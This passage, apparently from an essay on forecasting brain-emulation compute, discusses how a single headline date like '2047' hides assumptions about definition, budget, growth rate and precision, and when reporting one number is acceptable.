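> The chart shows how much computing power $100 million of processors can buy, compared with four estimates of what a brain-scale computer needs. Each step up the axis is a factor of ten. Level 6 needs 10,000 times as much computing power as level 5, which takes 22 to 35 years of growth. The bars run from the fast-trend date to the slow-trend date and are not probability ranges. The hollow point is a 64-bit speed; all other supply figures are 16-bit. The chart leaves out memory, links between chips, brain scanning and software.

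### The one-line version

A news report might reduce all this to "brain-scale computing by 2047". That is one of the dates in the table, but a reader who sees only this line doesn't learn:

- what the computer is supposed to do, although other definitions give dates from 2008 to 2082
- the budget, although $10 billion would bring the same requirement forward to 2029 or 2030
- the growth rate, and whether it includes growth in spending
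- whether the speed is a peak or a sustained figure, and at what precision
- how good the evidence is that level 5 is detailed enough
- that nobody could build the emulation in 2047 without a brain scan and a working model

The word "by" also makes 2047 sound like a deadline. In the specimen, it is the date projected from the slower of two trends, with no probability attached.

### What the specimen costs

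The specimen needs several hundred words and an eight-column table, which won't fit in a news story and is hard to read on a phone. Readers have to work out which row they care about, and giving the four rows equal space can make them look equally likely. The difference between how much computing a model needs and whether it is detailed enough also needs explaining.

A forecaster can avoid some of this burden by putting the summary sentence at the top, the chart below it, and the table and arithmetic at the end. EFSA similarly writes for three levels of reader, and a news story can open with a simple message before adding detail.

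The forecaster should also write the shortest version of the forecast, since someone will shorten the report. For readers interested in level 5, it could read, "On two price trends, $100 million will buy enough processing power for an electrophysiological brain emulation between 2040 and 2047, if that level of detail is enough." This leaves out a lot, but it includes the definition, the budget and the main condition.

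A forecaster can use a single number if it is a stated input to a calculation that they rerun with other values. For example, a forecast might estimate how many human-equivalent AI systems the two largest AI sites could run at once. The sites have a combined 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is enough for two million systems if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, 2,000 if each needs 10^18, and two if each needs 10^21. The forecaster can start with 10^15 as long as the report gives the other two answers beside it.

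One value of R is also enough if the conclusion doesn't change across the plausible range. For example, $100 million already buys more processing power than the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. If that range is right, raw processing power isn't the obstacle, whichever value in it the report uses.

A bet also needs a single threshold, such as the first year in which $100 million buys 10^21 FLOP/s of 16-bit peak speed. Two people who disagree about how much computing power brain emulation requires could still agree on who had won.
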